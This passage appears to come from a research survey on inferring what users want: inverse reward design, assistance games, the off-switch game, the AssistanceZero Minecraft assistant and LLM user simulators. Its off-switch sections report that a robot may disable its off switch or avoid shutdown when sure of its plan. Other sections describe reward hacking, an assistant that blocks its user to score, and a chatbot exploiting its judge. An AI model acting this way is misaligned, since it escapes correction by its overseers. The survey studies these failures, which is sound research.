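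Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. The first is acceptable to 90% of users and the second to 60%, but the second sounds more confident, so s is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With α = 0.6, the rewards are 0.58 and 0.72.

| | Share of confident answers | Share of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 75% |
| λ = 0.1 | 80% | 66% |
| λ = 0.05 | 94% | 62% |

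The reward model is mostly right here, since 60% of its weight is on what users want, and training still makes the answers worse.

### A written reward as evidence

A user who does write a reward function has also done something the agent can learn from. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that agents treat a written reward as evidence about the true one instead of as its definition. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that works reasonably well there:

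P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment)

Suppose the user writes a reward of 1 for reaching the desk and nothing about the rug, when her only alternative was to add a penalty of 0.5 for the rug. The robot again starts with a probability of 0.3 that she minds, and uses β = 5. If the office she pictured contained the rug, leaving out the penalty suggests that she does not mind, and the probability falls to about 0.10. If that office had no rug, both rewards would have produced the same delivery, so the omission gives the robot no information and the probability stays at 0.3.

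The robot still has to decide what to do when it meets a rug for the first time. If it maximises the expected return, it crosses the rug, as calculated above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent maximise the return under the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible. In the worst case, crossing earns 0.36 and going round earns 0.656, so the robot goes round.

In a test on simulated maps, the designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted mostly avoided the lava, even when nothing in its sensor data was labelled as lava. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they sometimes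 mistook lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They simulated a designer who made random errors, so the experiments provide little evidence about the systematic mistakes that real people make. For example, the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often forgot that rewards add up over time, and a reward function written with that mistake does not work well even in the environment it was designed for.

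Two later methods deal with the same problem differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the written reward, has a person compare the resulting behaviour with that of a trusted policy, and corrects the reward only at the steps where it was wrongly high. The user can then start from a rough reward, and her comparisons focus on the places where the agent exploits it.

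### Preferences and mistakes

All these methods assume that the agent knows roughly how the user's choices depend on what she wants. Ideally, the agent would learn this from her behaviour too, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine it.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all her biases. Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The user's walk round the rug therefore has explanations such as these:

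- She minds the rug and plans well.
- She likes treading on the rug and plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing and goes round regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the movements she makes, and never looks beyond the next one.

Watching her in more environments helps with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but not with this one. Even if the agent knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, all four explanations still fit. As a result, whatever policy the agent follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest loss any policy could cause.

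Preferring the simplest explanation gives the agent little help in choosing among these four, they argue in the second half of their paper. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any explanation of the user's behaviour can also compute that behaviour, and a few more lines turn the behaviour into the third or fourth explanation above. Their programs are therefore never much longer than that of the simplest explanation available. It also takes only a few lines to turn the first explanation into the second, by reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner.

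Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language in which the operations involved are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of those buyers' behavior has to specify how strong the effect is for each product.

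This last step is argued for but not proven, though the practical conclusion hardly depends on it. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the absurd ones, so the agent still cannot use simplicity to choose it.

Yet people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that an agent needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. The noisy-rational model contains one, since it rules out a user who systematically does the opposite of what she wants.

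Another way to avoid the theorem is to give the agent examples of behaviour for which somebody already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network on many tasks, each with examples of how people behaved and the correct reward for a sample of states. The network learns to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. The supplied rewards add information from outside the behaviour, and the method is only as good as those rewards. Researchers have done the reverse with professional tennis players, inferring beliefs from a known goal. Rawat and Rust explain that because a server clearly wants to win the game, the choice of where to serve reveals what the player believes about each option.

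The theorem still applies when the agent asks the user what she wants, because her answers are behaviour too. So the agent has to assume that she usually means what she says, even in a dialogue where she reflects on her own choices. Most people would accept this assumption, which is much weaker than assuming that she plans almost perfectly.

### How wrong can the user model be?

Every practical user model is wrong in some way. Skalse and Abate note that people tend not to discount the future by the standard formula and are often sensitive to risk, while most methods model neither tendency. Inferring the goal therefore depends on whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

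In general, the agent may not be able to infer the goal from what the user does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the agent's model of the user can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, arbitrarily small errors in this model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

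In the coffee example, a modest error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred penalty. If the user plans with a discount factor of 0.99, she goes round the rug as soon as her penalty exceeds about 0.02. A robot that assumes 0.9 infers from her detour that the penalty is at least 0.171, more than eight times as much.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for users who are slightly mistaken about their objective or more random than the agent assumes. For these users, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as their own behaviour would. A wrong rationality parameter β just rescales the reward, because the noisy-rational model depends only on β multiplied by the reward.

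This holds only if the agent can rescale every reward and penalty. Suppose the user goes round the rug 81% of the time, which fits β = 5 and a penalty of 0.5, but the robot assumes β = 10. If the robot can also adjust the reward for reaching the desk with the coffee, it infers a reward of 0.5 and a rug penalty of 0.25, and makes the same decisions as before. If it fixes the reward at 1, it infers a penalty of 0.34 and would accept a detour of at most seven steps to spare the rug, while the user would accept ten.

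The two groups of results are compatible because they concern different errors. The 2026 guarantee requires that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains what the user does in every environment. A user who wrongly thinks the short route is blocked violates this condition. She seems to dislike rugs strongly in this office but to be indifferent to them in the next one, where she knows the way is clear. False beliefs about the world can therefore mislead the agent more than ordinary carelessness can.

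Users may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her choices become nearly optimal on average. The agent can then learn which option she likes best, but nothing reliable about the rest. A user who watches thrillers every night may dislike all other films or like them just as much.

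The agent can infer more from a user who stays noisily rational while her estimates of her own preferences improve. It counts how often she picks each option and takes the logarithms of those counts, which reverses the noisy-rational formula. Under the paper's assumptions, the average error shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices, although the guarantee is weak if there are options she hardly ever picks. Her lapses help the agent because they show how she ranks the films that are not her favourites.

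*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to infer rewards from behaviour without choosing a user model. The network came close to the best possible score on an existing test with imperfect behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. It can also learn from gestures, which make no sense as attempts to earn reward. But its users have to behave like the people in its training data, so an agent trained on users who know their office might misread a user who does not.

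### A reward model that people can inspect

*RDA* (2026) points out that learned reward functions are hard to correct when they are wrong. One reason is that many methods learn the reward and the policy together. They repeatedly train a policy on the current reward, compare it with the user's behaviour and adjust the reward. The learned reward can therefore depend on the agent and environment used in training.

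Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged ant that shows why it can matter to separate the reward from the way the agent's body works. One method learned to imitate expert behaviour without separating the two, and its ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two legs. A second method did separate them, and its reward allowed the damaged ant to learn a new way of crawling. The second method's guarantee holds only if nothing in the world happens by chance and the reward depends only on the state.

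*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward model without training any policy. The model uses only expert data and scores each state by how well it fits those data. A separate, adjustable function converts the score into a reward. People could then inspect the model, correct it and reuse it for another agent.

The proposal also includes a maintenance cycle called the Alignment Flywheel. Automated testers search for states with suspicious scores, and a human expert reviews the most informative cases. The expert's corrections go into the model as a local patch or, if necessary, a change to the whole conversion function. Before anyone accepts a patch, further tests check that it has not created new faults or spoiled good behaviour. So far this is a plan, illustrated with a toy world in which an audit finds one region with a false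 score and a patch corrects it.

The proposal makes errors easier to repair but does not improve the first inference. Rewarding the agent for being where experts have been resembles the fourth explanation of the walk round the rug, that the user wants whatever she happens to do. If she avoided the short route because she thought it was blocked, the model would give that route a low score. Somebody would have to notice the low score and know it was a mistake.

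The model's effect also depends on how the agent uses it. Malomgré and Simoens suggest adding it to the main reward as a potential-based hint, but such a hint could not correct a main reward that ignores the rug. For agents that would otherwise be unsafe, they propose a hard penalty instead, which can change the route.

They expect experts to do the inspecting. An end-user would probably find a map of scores no easier to check than a table of rewards. In Rani and colleagues' study, people were much better at recognising the behaviour that a reward function leads to, so an end-user might do better by watching an agent use the edited model. That would require training a policy on the model after each edit, a step the proposal leaves out.

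## What changes when the user and the agent work on the task together?

A robot that infers the rug penalty by watching its user fetch coffee assumes that she walks as she would if she were alone. But she usually knows that the robot is there. She can go round the rug to show the robot that it should too, or stop the robot when it heads for the short cut, and the robot can wait to see what she does before it acts. An assistance game treats the user and the robot as players who share one reward, which only the user knows.

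The game has the states, transition function and discount factor of a Markov decision process, with three changes:

- The user and the agent each have their own actions, a_H and a_R, and the next state depends on both.
- A parameter θ describes what the user wants. She sees it and the agent doesn't, but both know how likely each value was at the start.
- Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

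A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the joint return

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where the sum runs over the steps t of the game. In the coffee example, θ could be the rug penalty c. The user's policy can depend on it, while the agent's can depend only on what it has observed.

Fern and colleagues studied an earlier version of this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), where a helper works out a user's hidden goal while helping her reach it. They modelled the user as part of the environment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treated her as a player in a game, so the theory also covers what she should do to help the agent understand her. They criticised ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on two grounds. Taken literally, it gives the robot the user's own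 reward function, so a robot that watches people drink coffee would learn to seek coffee for itself. It also assumes that the user works as efficiently as she would alone, so it doesn't allow for her explaining a step or showing the robot where the spare coffee is.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard, but θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't, so the agent needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision maker who cannot see part of the state.

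### Watching and teaching

The shared reward gives the agent a reason to learn and the user a reason to teach, so neither needs a separate reward for doing so. For example, if the robot that assigns a probability of 0.3 to its user minding the rug delivers the coffee at once, it crosses the rug and has an expected return of 0.675. If it first watches her fetch one coffee herself, and she is noisily rational with β = 5 as before, it will then take whichever route she took, and its expected return rises to 0.713.

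However, with γ = 0.9, waiting one step reduces the return by a tenth, which is more than the robot gains by watching. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if the robot has nothing else to do at the time, or can use what it learns for later deliveries.

The user can do better than just let the robot watch her. If she took care to avoid the worse route while the robot watched, it would always copy the right one, and its expected return would be 0.764.

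A user working with an agent should sometimes do something that would be a mistake if she were alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a user and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The user makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

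Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to choose this way concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It then uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

If the user makes one of each and the agent then makes 50 of each, the output is worth 51, whatever θ is. If she makes two staples and the agent makes 90 more, it is worth 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). If she acted as if she were alone, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

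Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this with simulated users who steered a robot around a map. One user took the efficient route, going straight to the best spot and staying there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When the user chose an instructive path that included the other good spots, the robot did significantly better afterwards. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give instructive demonstrations, which an algorithm would misinterpret if it assumed efficient behaviour.

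All this assumes that the user and the robot have the same goal. A robot that serves several people at once has a harder job, because people whose wishes differ may have a reason to mislead it (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*).

### Letting the user stop the robot

An agent that is unsure of the reward also has a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a plan whose value to the user is U. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot has three options:

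- It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. A rational user allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than the better of the first two options:

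E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the plan is good.

In the coffee example, suppose the user can send the robot the long way round the rug. Crossing the rug is better than going round it by 0.154 if she doesn't mind and worse by 0.296 if she does. If the probability that she minds is 0.3, crossing without waiting for her is better than going round by 0.019 on average, and letting her decide is better by 0.108. The model doesn't penalise waiting, which favours letting her decide.

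Waiting has no advantage once the robot is certain. If it is sure that U is positive, it expects a rational user to say yes, so waiting is worth the same as acting. If it also expects her to make mistakes, waiting is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they work out the advantage of waiting as

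σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the plan rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices depend strongly on what the plan is worth to her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

The coffee robot lets a noisily rational user (β = 5) decide only when it puts the probability that she minds it crossing the rug between about 0.17 and 0.66. At lower probabilities it crosses without waiting for her, and at higher ones it goes around without proposing the short route.

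This is a serious weakness if the user model is wrong. If a user takes the long way round three times because she mistakenly thinks the short route is blocked, a robot that doesn't allow for her mistake will assign a probability of 0.88 to her caring about the rug. The robot then always goes round, and she never gets a chance to tell it that she doesn't care about the rug. The bad inference has removed the uncertainty that was supposed to keep the robot open to correction.

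Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also note that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information from that source, and then decide for itself.

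*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the user knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes avoids being switched off even if the user is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot can see spilled water on the long route. It may expect the user to stop it at the rug only because she doesn't know about the spill, and so cross it anyway. The paper also finds that allowing a limited amount of communication between the two can make the robot defer less often.

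### When the robot expects a hint

A robot can be impossible to correct even if it has disabled nothing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a user and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the robot places the last.

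Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and assumes that the user places her block as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put it at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is fine, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When she does put the block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

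The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the last block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below a third, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes its user has thought about how a robot will respond. A user who wants the tall shape is better off putting her block on top, because even the simple robot then infers her goal correctly, whereas it might guess wrong if she put the block at the side. The proposed robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape. If it assumes the user is perfectly rational, it becomes certain of her goal after one move, whatever probabilities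 it started with. If it assumes β = 5 instead, the probability it assigns to the right shape in this example rises to 0.71, which is still enough for it to build that shape.

Giving the hint doesn't set the user back, since each move is correct for the shape it indicates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in every game with this property, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result. But they tested the method only in simulation, and it depends on users reasoning this way.

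If 80% of users want the tall shape and none of them thinks about the robot, half of that 80% will put their block at the side. The robot that expects hints then builds the wrong shape for 40% of all users, while the simpler robot does so for only 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of objection by pointing out that their robot responds more to what the user does, which gives her more control over the outcome. This is a good reason to prefer their robot for daily users, who can learn how it reacts, but a weaker one for first-time users.

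If a user and an agent cannot work out a convention by reasoning, they may have to learn one by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user whose wishes vary from round to round and an agent that sees only her action before it responds. If she has ten possible wishes and each side has five actions, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

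The first efficient algorithms with a guarantee ensure that, over many rounds, the user and the agent together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee requires the user to follow an algorithm too, and to change her strategy rarely enough for the agent to keep up, which few end-users would do.

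### Building a house in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A user and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the user sees the blueprint. At each step, both can move, place one of several types of block, or break a block. Both receive a reward equal to the decrease in the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken, so placing a correct block earns 1 and placing a wrong one loses 1.

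Some help requires little knowledge of the user's goal. For example, an assistant can dig a building's foundation as soon as the user has marked its outline, but it needs specific information about the goal to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed the user's policy, using a program that imitated recorded players, and then looked for the assistant that worked best with it. This solves the game only for the assistant, since the simulated user doesn't learn to teach. They began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

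PPO failed almost completely. The reward was noisy because it depended on the user's actions as well as the assistant's, and because a sensible guess about the house could still be wrong. The clearest pattern in this feedback was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

The researchers got slightly better results from PPO by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an incentive to place correct ones. They warn that the first change could be dangerous because the user and the assistant would no longer share a reward, so the assistant may gain by keeping the user from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

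| Assistant | House completed | Simulated user's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In a board game, the program knows the rules and the score. Here it knows neither what the user will do next nor what a block is worth, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

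- The policy head suggests promising actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The user head gives the probability of each action the user might take next.

Before each move, the assistant simulates many continuations. It picks either an action that has done well in earlier simulations or one that the policy head rates highly but it has not yet tried much. It then samples the user's action from the user head, works out how the house would look, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the value head's estimate to update its estimates of the actions that led there, then starts a new simulation. The more often the assistant has picked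 an action in these simulations, the more likely it is to take that action.

During training, the network learns to predict the true house and the user's actual moves, which the simulated game reveals afterwards. It also learns to suggest the actions that the search chose. Once trained, the assistant did just as well without the search. An assistant without a memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, which makes sense if the assistant learns about the goal by watching the user.

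*MindZero* (2026), which also studies a helper that has to guess what someone is building, describes a trade-off in timing. A helper that commits to a guess too late has little left to contribute, but one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to start over.

### Which simulated user makes a good teacher?

An assistant that works well with a simulated user may still fail with people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users. Two learned to build houses efficiently through reinforcement learning, one in a way that approximates noisy rationality. Three learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 games, half of which included an experienced human helper. One imitator learned from the games with the helper, one from the games without, and one from both. The last three each combined one of these imitators with a search for actions that earn more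 reward.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted what real people did next, using cross-entropy (lower is better). They also checked whether each model built at a human pace. Finally, they trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models.

| Simulated user | Prediction error on people building alone | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
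| Efficient, approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all games | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation of all games, with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient models were far too fast and predicted people badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst overall. This is evidence against using the noisily rational model for long tasks, because people building a house differ from an efficient builder in more than random mistakes. The pure imitator predicted people best, but its small errors added up until it fell well behind human builders. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures and produced the best assistants, so the researchers used it from then on.

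The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained only by imitation, roughly as companies first train language models on examples of good answers. With the chosen simulated user, the imitation-trained assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the imitation-trained assistant had only a few recorded games of a human helper to learn from. The researchers left out the next step in training language models, reinforcement learning from people's preferences, because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. Their results therefore don't show that an assistance game works better than training on preferences.

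Sixteen people took part in the final test. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they were playing with. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
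| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest itself. No one had programmed this behaviour, but the theory predicts it for an agent that treats a correction as evidence about the goal.

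But unlike the camera owners in Goyal and colleagues' study, these users had an exact blueprint, so they never had to decide what they wanted, and their goal could not change halfway through.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach could train a chatbot. The chatbot's actions would be its messages, and θ would be a written task description hidden from it. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less from deceiving the user, because the judge would still check the result against the description. They did not try this, and the chatbot could instead learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, since the judge is also a language model.

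In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is nearly an assistance game, though they don't call it one. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as the assistant, in conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant did not.

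Only the simulated user varied. One version was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user, which is the usual method. Another had learned to write like a user from a large collection of real conversations. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Preferred the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
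|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the realistic user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the realistic user vs trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People noticed no improvement from training the assistant with the role-playing user, although the judges' average score for its conversations with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic user, the same assistant scored only 72.9. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, so the assistant had learned to serve a kind of user that few real people resemble. Using a larger model for the simulated user helped when the model was trained on real messages, but not when it was role-playing.

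This is consistent with the Minecraft results, where the simulated users that behaved most like people also produced the best assistants. But the gains with real people are modest and come from writing tasks. On a separate set of real requests, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference for mathematics or programming, where an answer depends less on what a particular user wants.

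In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) deal with goals that nobody can list in advance, which neither of the earlier groups did. They replace the fixed θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. A user may ask for cake ingredients, then explain that she wants a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must not contain dairy. After each exchange, their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals and drop the ones that no longer fit. In one version, the model compares the remaining sets in pairs, and those that win most often guide the agent's next action or question.

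GOOD was tested on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, with language models as both the users and the judges. In each, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked only from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. This comparison favours GOOD because the better version was picked after the results were known. GOOD also scored much higher on how well a judge could trace its actions to goals, but this was nearly guaranteed because the scoring penalised any agent that did not display its goals.

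In a smaller test, the researchers gave the method 30 multiple-choice questions, with the answers reworded as goals. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate found it about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only 33% of the time, no better than the other methods. An assistance game is based on the assumption that the true θ is among the possibilities the agent considers, and this seems to be the hardest part to get right when requests are open-ended.

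## When should the agent ask, and what should it ask?

A robot that is unsure about the rug can ask its user instead of watching her or waiting for her to stop it. But every question takes some of her time and attention, so the robot has to decide whether the answer is useful enough to justify asking.

### What an answer is worth

As before, a robot that assigns a probability of 0.3 to its user minding the rug will cross it if it acts at once, with an expected return of 0.675. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it goes round when she minds and crosses when she doesn't:

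0.3 × 0.656 + 0.7 × 0.81 ≈ 0.764

The answer is therefore worth about 0.089. The agent should ask if the user's effort in answering, measured in the same units as the reward, is less than that.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language-model agents. They take it from decision theory, where Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out in 1961. Let b be the agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each thing the user might want, and let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under that belief. Each possible answer y to a question leads to a new belief b_y, so

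value of the question = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. Once no question is worth its cost, it acts.

| Probability that she minds | Best return without asking | Return after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.765 (across) | 0.795 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 (across) | 0.764 | 0.089 |
| 0.34 | 0.657 (across) | 0.758 | 0.101 |
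| 0.5 | 0.656 (round) | 0.733 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 (round) | 0.671 | 0.015 |

The robot is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5, but the answer is most useful at about 0.34, where the robot is close to changing its route. An answer that cannot change what the robot does is of no use, even if the robot learns a lot about the user from it.

The value of a question also depends on what is at stake. If minding the rug meant a penalty of only 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same question at a probability of 0.3 would be worth 0.008. An answer that holds for the next hundred deliveries is worth about a hundred times as much as one that holds for a single delivery. Delay also lowers the value, as it did when the robot watched her first. If asking takes one step, the question is worth only 0.012, even if the user doesn't mind answering it.

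### Places the user never mentions

In this example, the robot already knows what it is unsure about. Tulli and colleagues consider a user who leaves something out because she thinks it will happen anyway. A tourist asks an agent for a route to the art museum. She would like to see the city centre on the way, but she doesn't mention it because every route she can imagine passes through it. The agent may send her by metro, which she doesn't know exists, and she would miss the centre.

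The method rests on two definitions:

- A **bottleneck state** is a state that every possible path from the start to the goal passes through.
- An **implicit subgoal** is a bottleneck state in the user's task model that she also wants the agent to visit.

The agent looks for the bottlenecks in each of its possible user models, which differ only in the effects of actions. To test a state, it plans a route with a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for passing through that state. If the best plan still has a positive value, the agent can reach the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. For this test, the agent replaces every chance event with separate actions, one for each possible outcome. This doesn't change the bottlenecks, and it leaves only finitely many models to check, even if the original set was infinite.

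The bottlenecks together form the list of candidates. The agent then looks for a policy that is sure to pass through every one of them on its way to the goal. If it finds one, it follows that policy without asking anything. Otherwise it has to ask. Like the linear-program method of Mechergui and Sreedharan, the agent asks only when its model conflicts with the user's, but it also plans the order of its questions.

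Let B be the candidates that the agent has not asked about yet, and K the ones that the user has confirmed. Asking about candidate s next has an expected total cost of

Q(B, K, s) = C(s) + P(s is wanted) × V(B without s, K with s) + P(s is not wanted) × V(B without s, K)

C(s) is the cost of the question itself, and V is the minimum expected cost of the remaining questions. V is 0 when some policy achieves everything in B and K, so the agent can start, or when no policy achieves everything in K, which shows that the agent cannot satisfy the user.

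In the tourist example, suppose the candidates are "cross the river" and "pass through the centre". Roadworks have closed the bridges, so the agent can pass through the centre but can't cross the river. Each question carries a penalty of 1.

- If the agent asks about the river first, one question is enough. If she wants the crossing, no route will do. If she doesn't, the agent can include the centre and set off.
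- If the agent asks about the centre first, it still has to ask about the river, whatever she answers. This costs 2.

If the tourist doesn't care about the river, the agent takes her through the centre without finding out whether she wanted to see the centre. If she does want the river crossing, the method only establishes that the agent cannot give her everything she wants, and it doesn't search for the best alternative.

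### Which question comes first?

Tulli and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem. The agent should first ask about the candidates it cannot achieve, in any order, and plan only its questions about the others. This saves a lot of computation, because each candidate included in the planning can be wanted, unwanted or still open, which triples the number of situations to consider.

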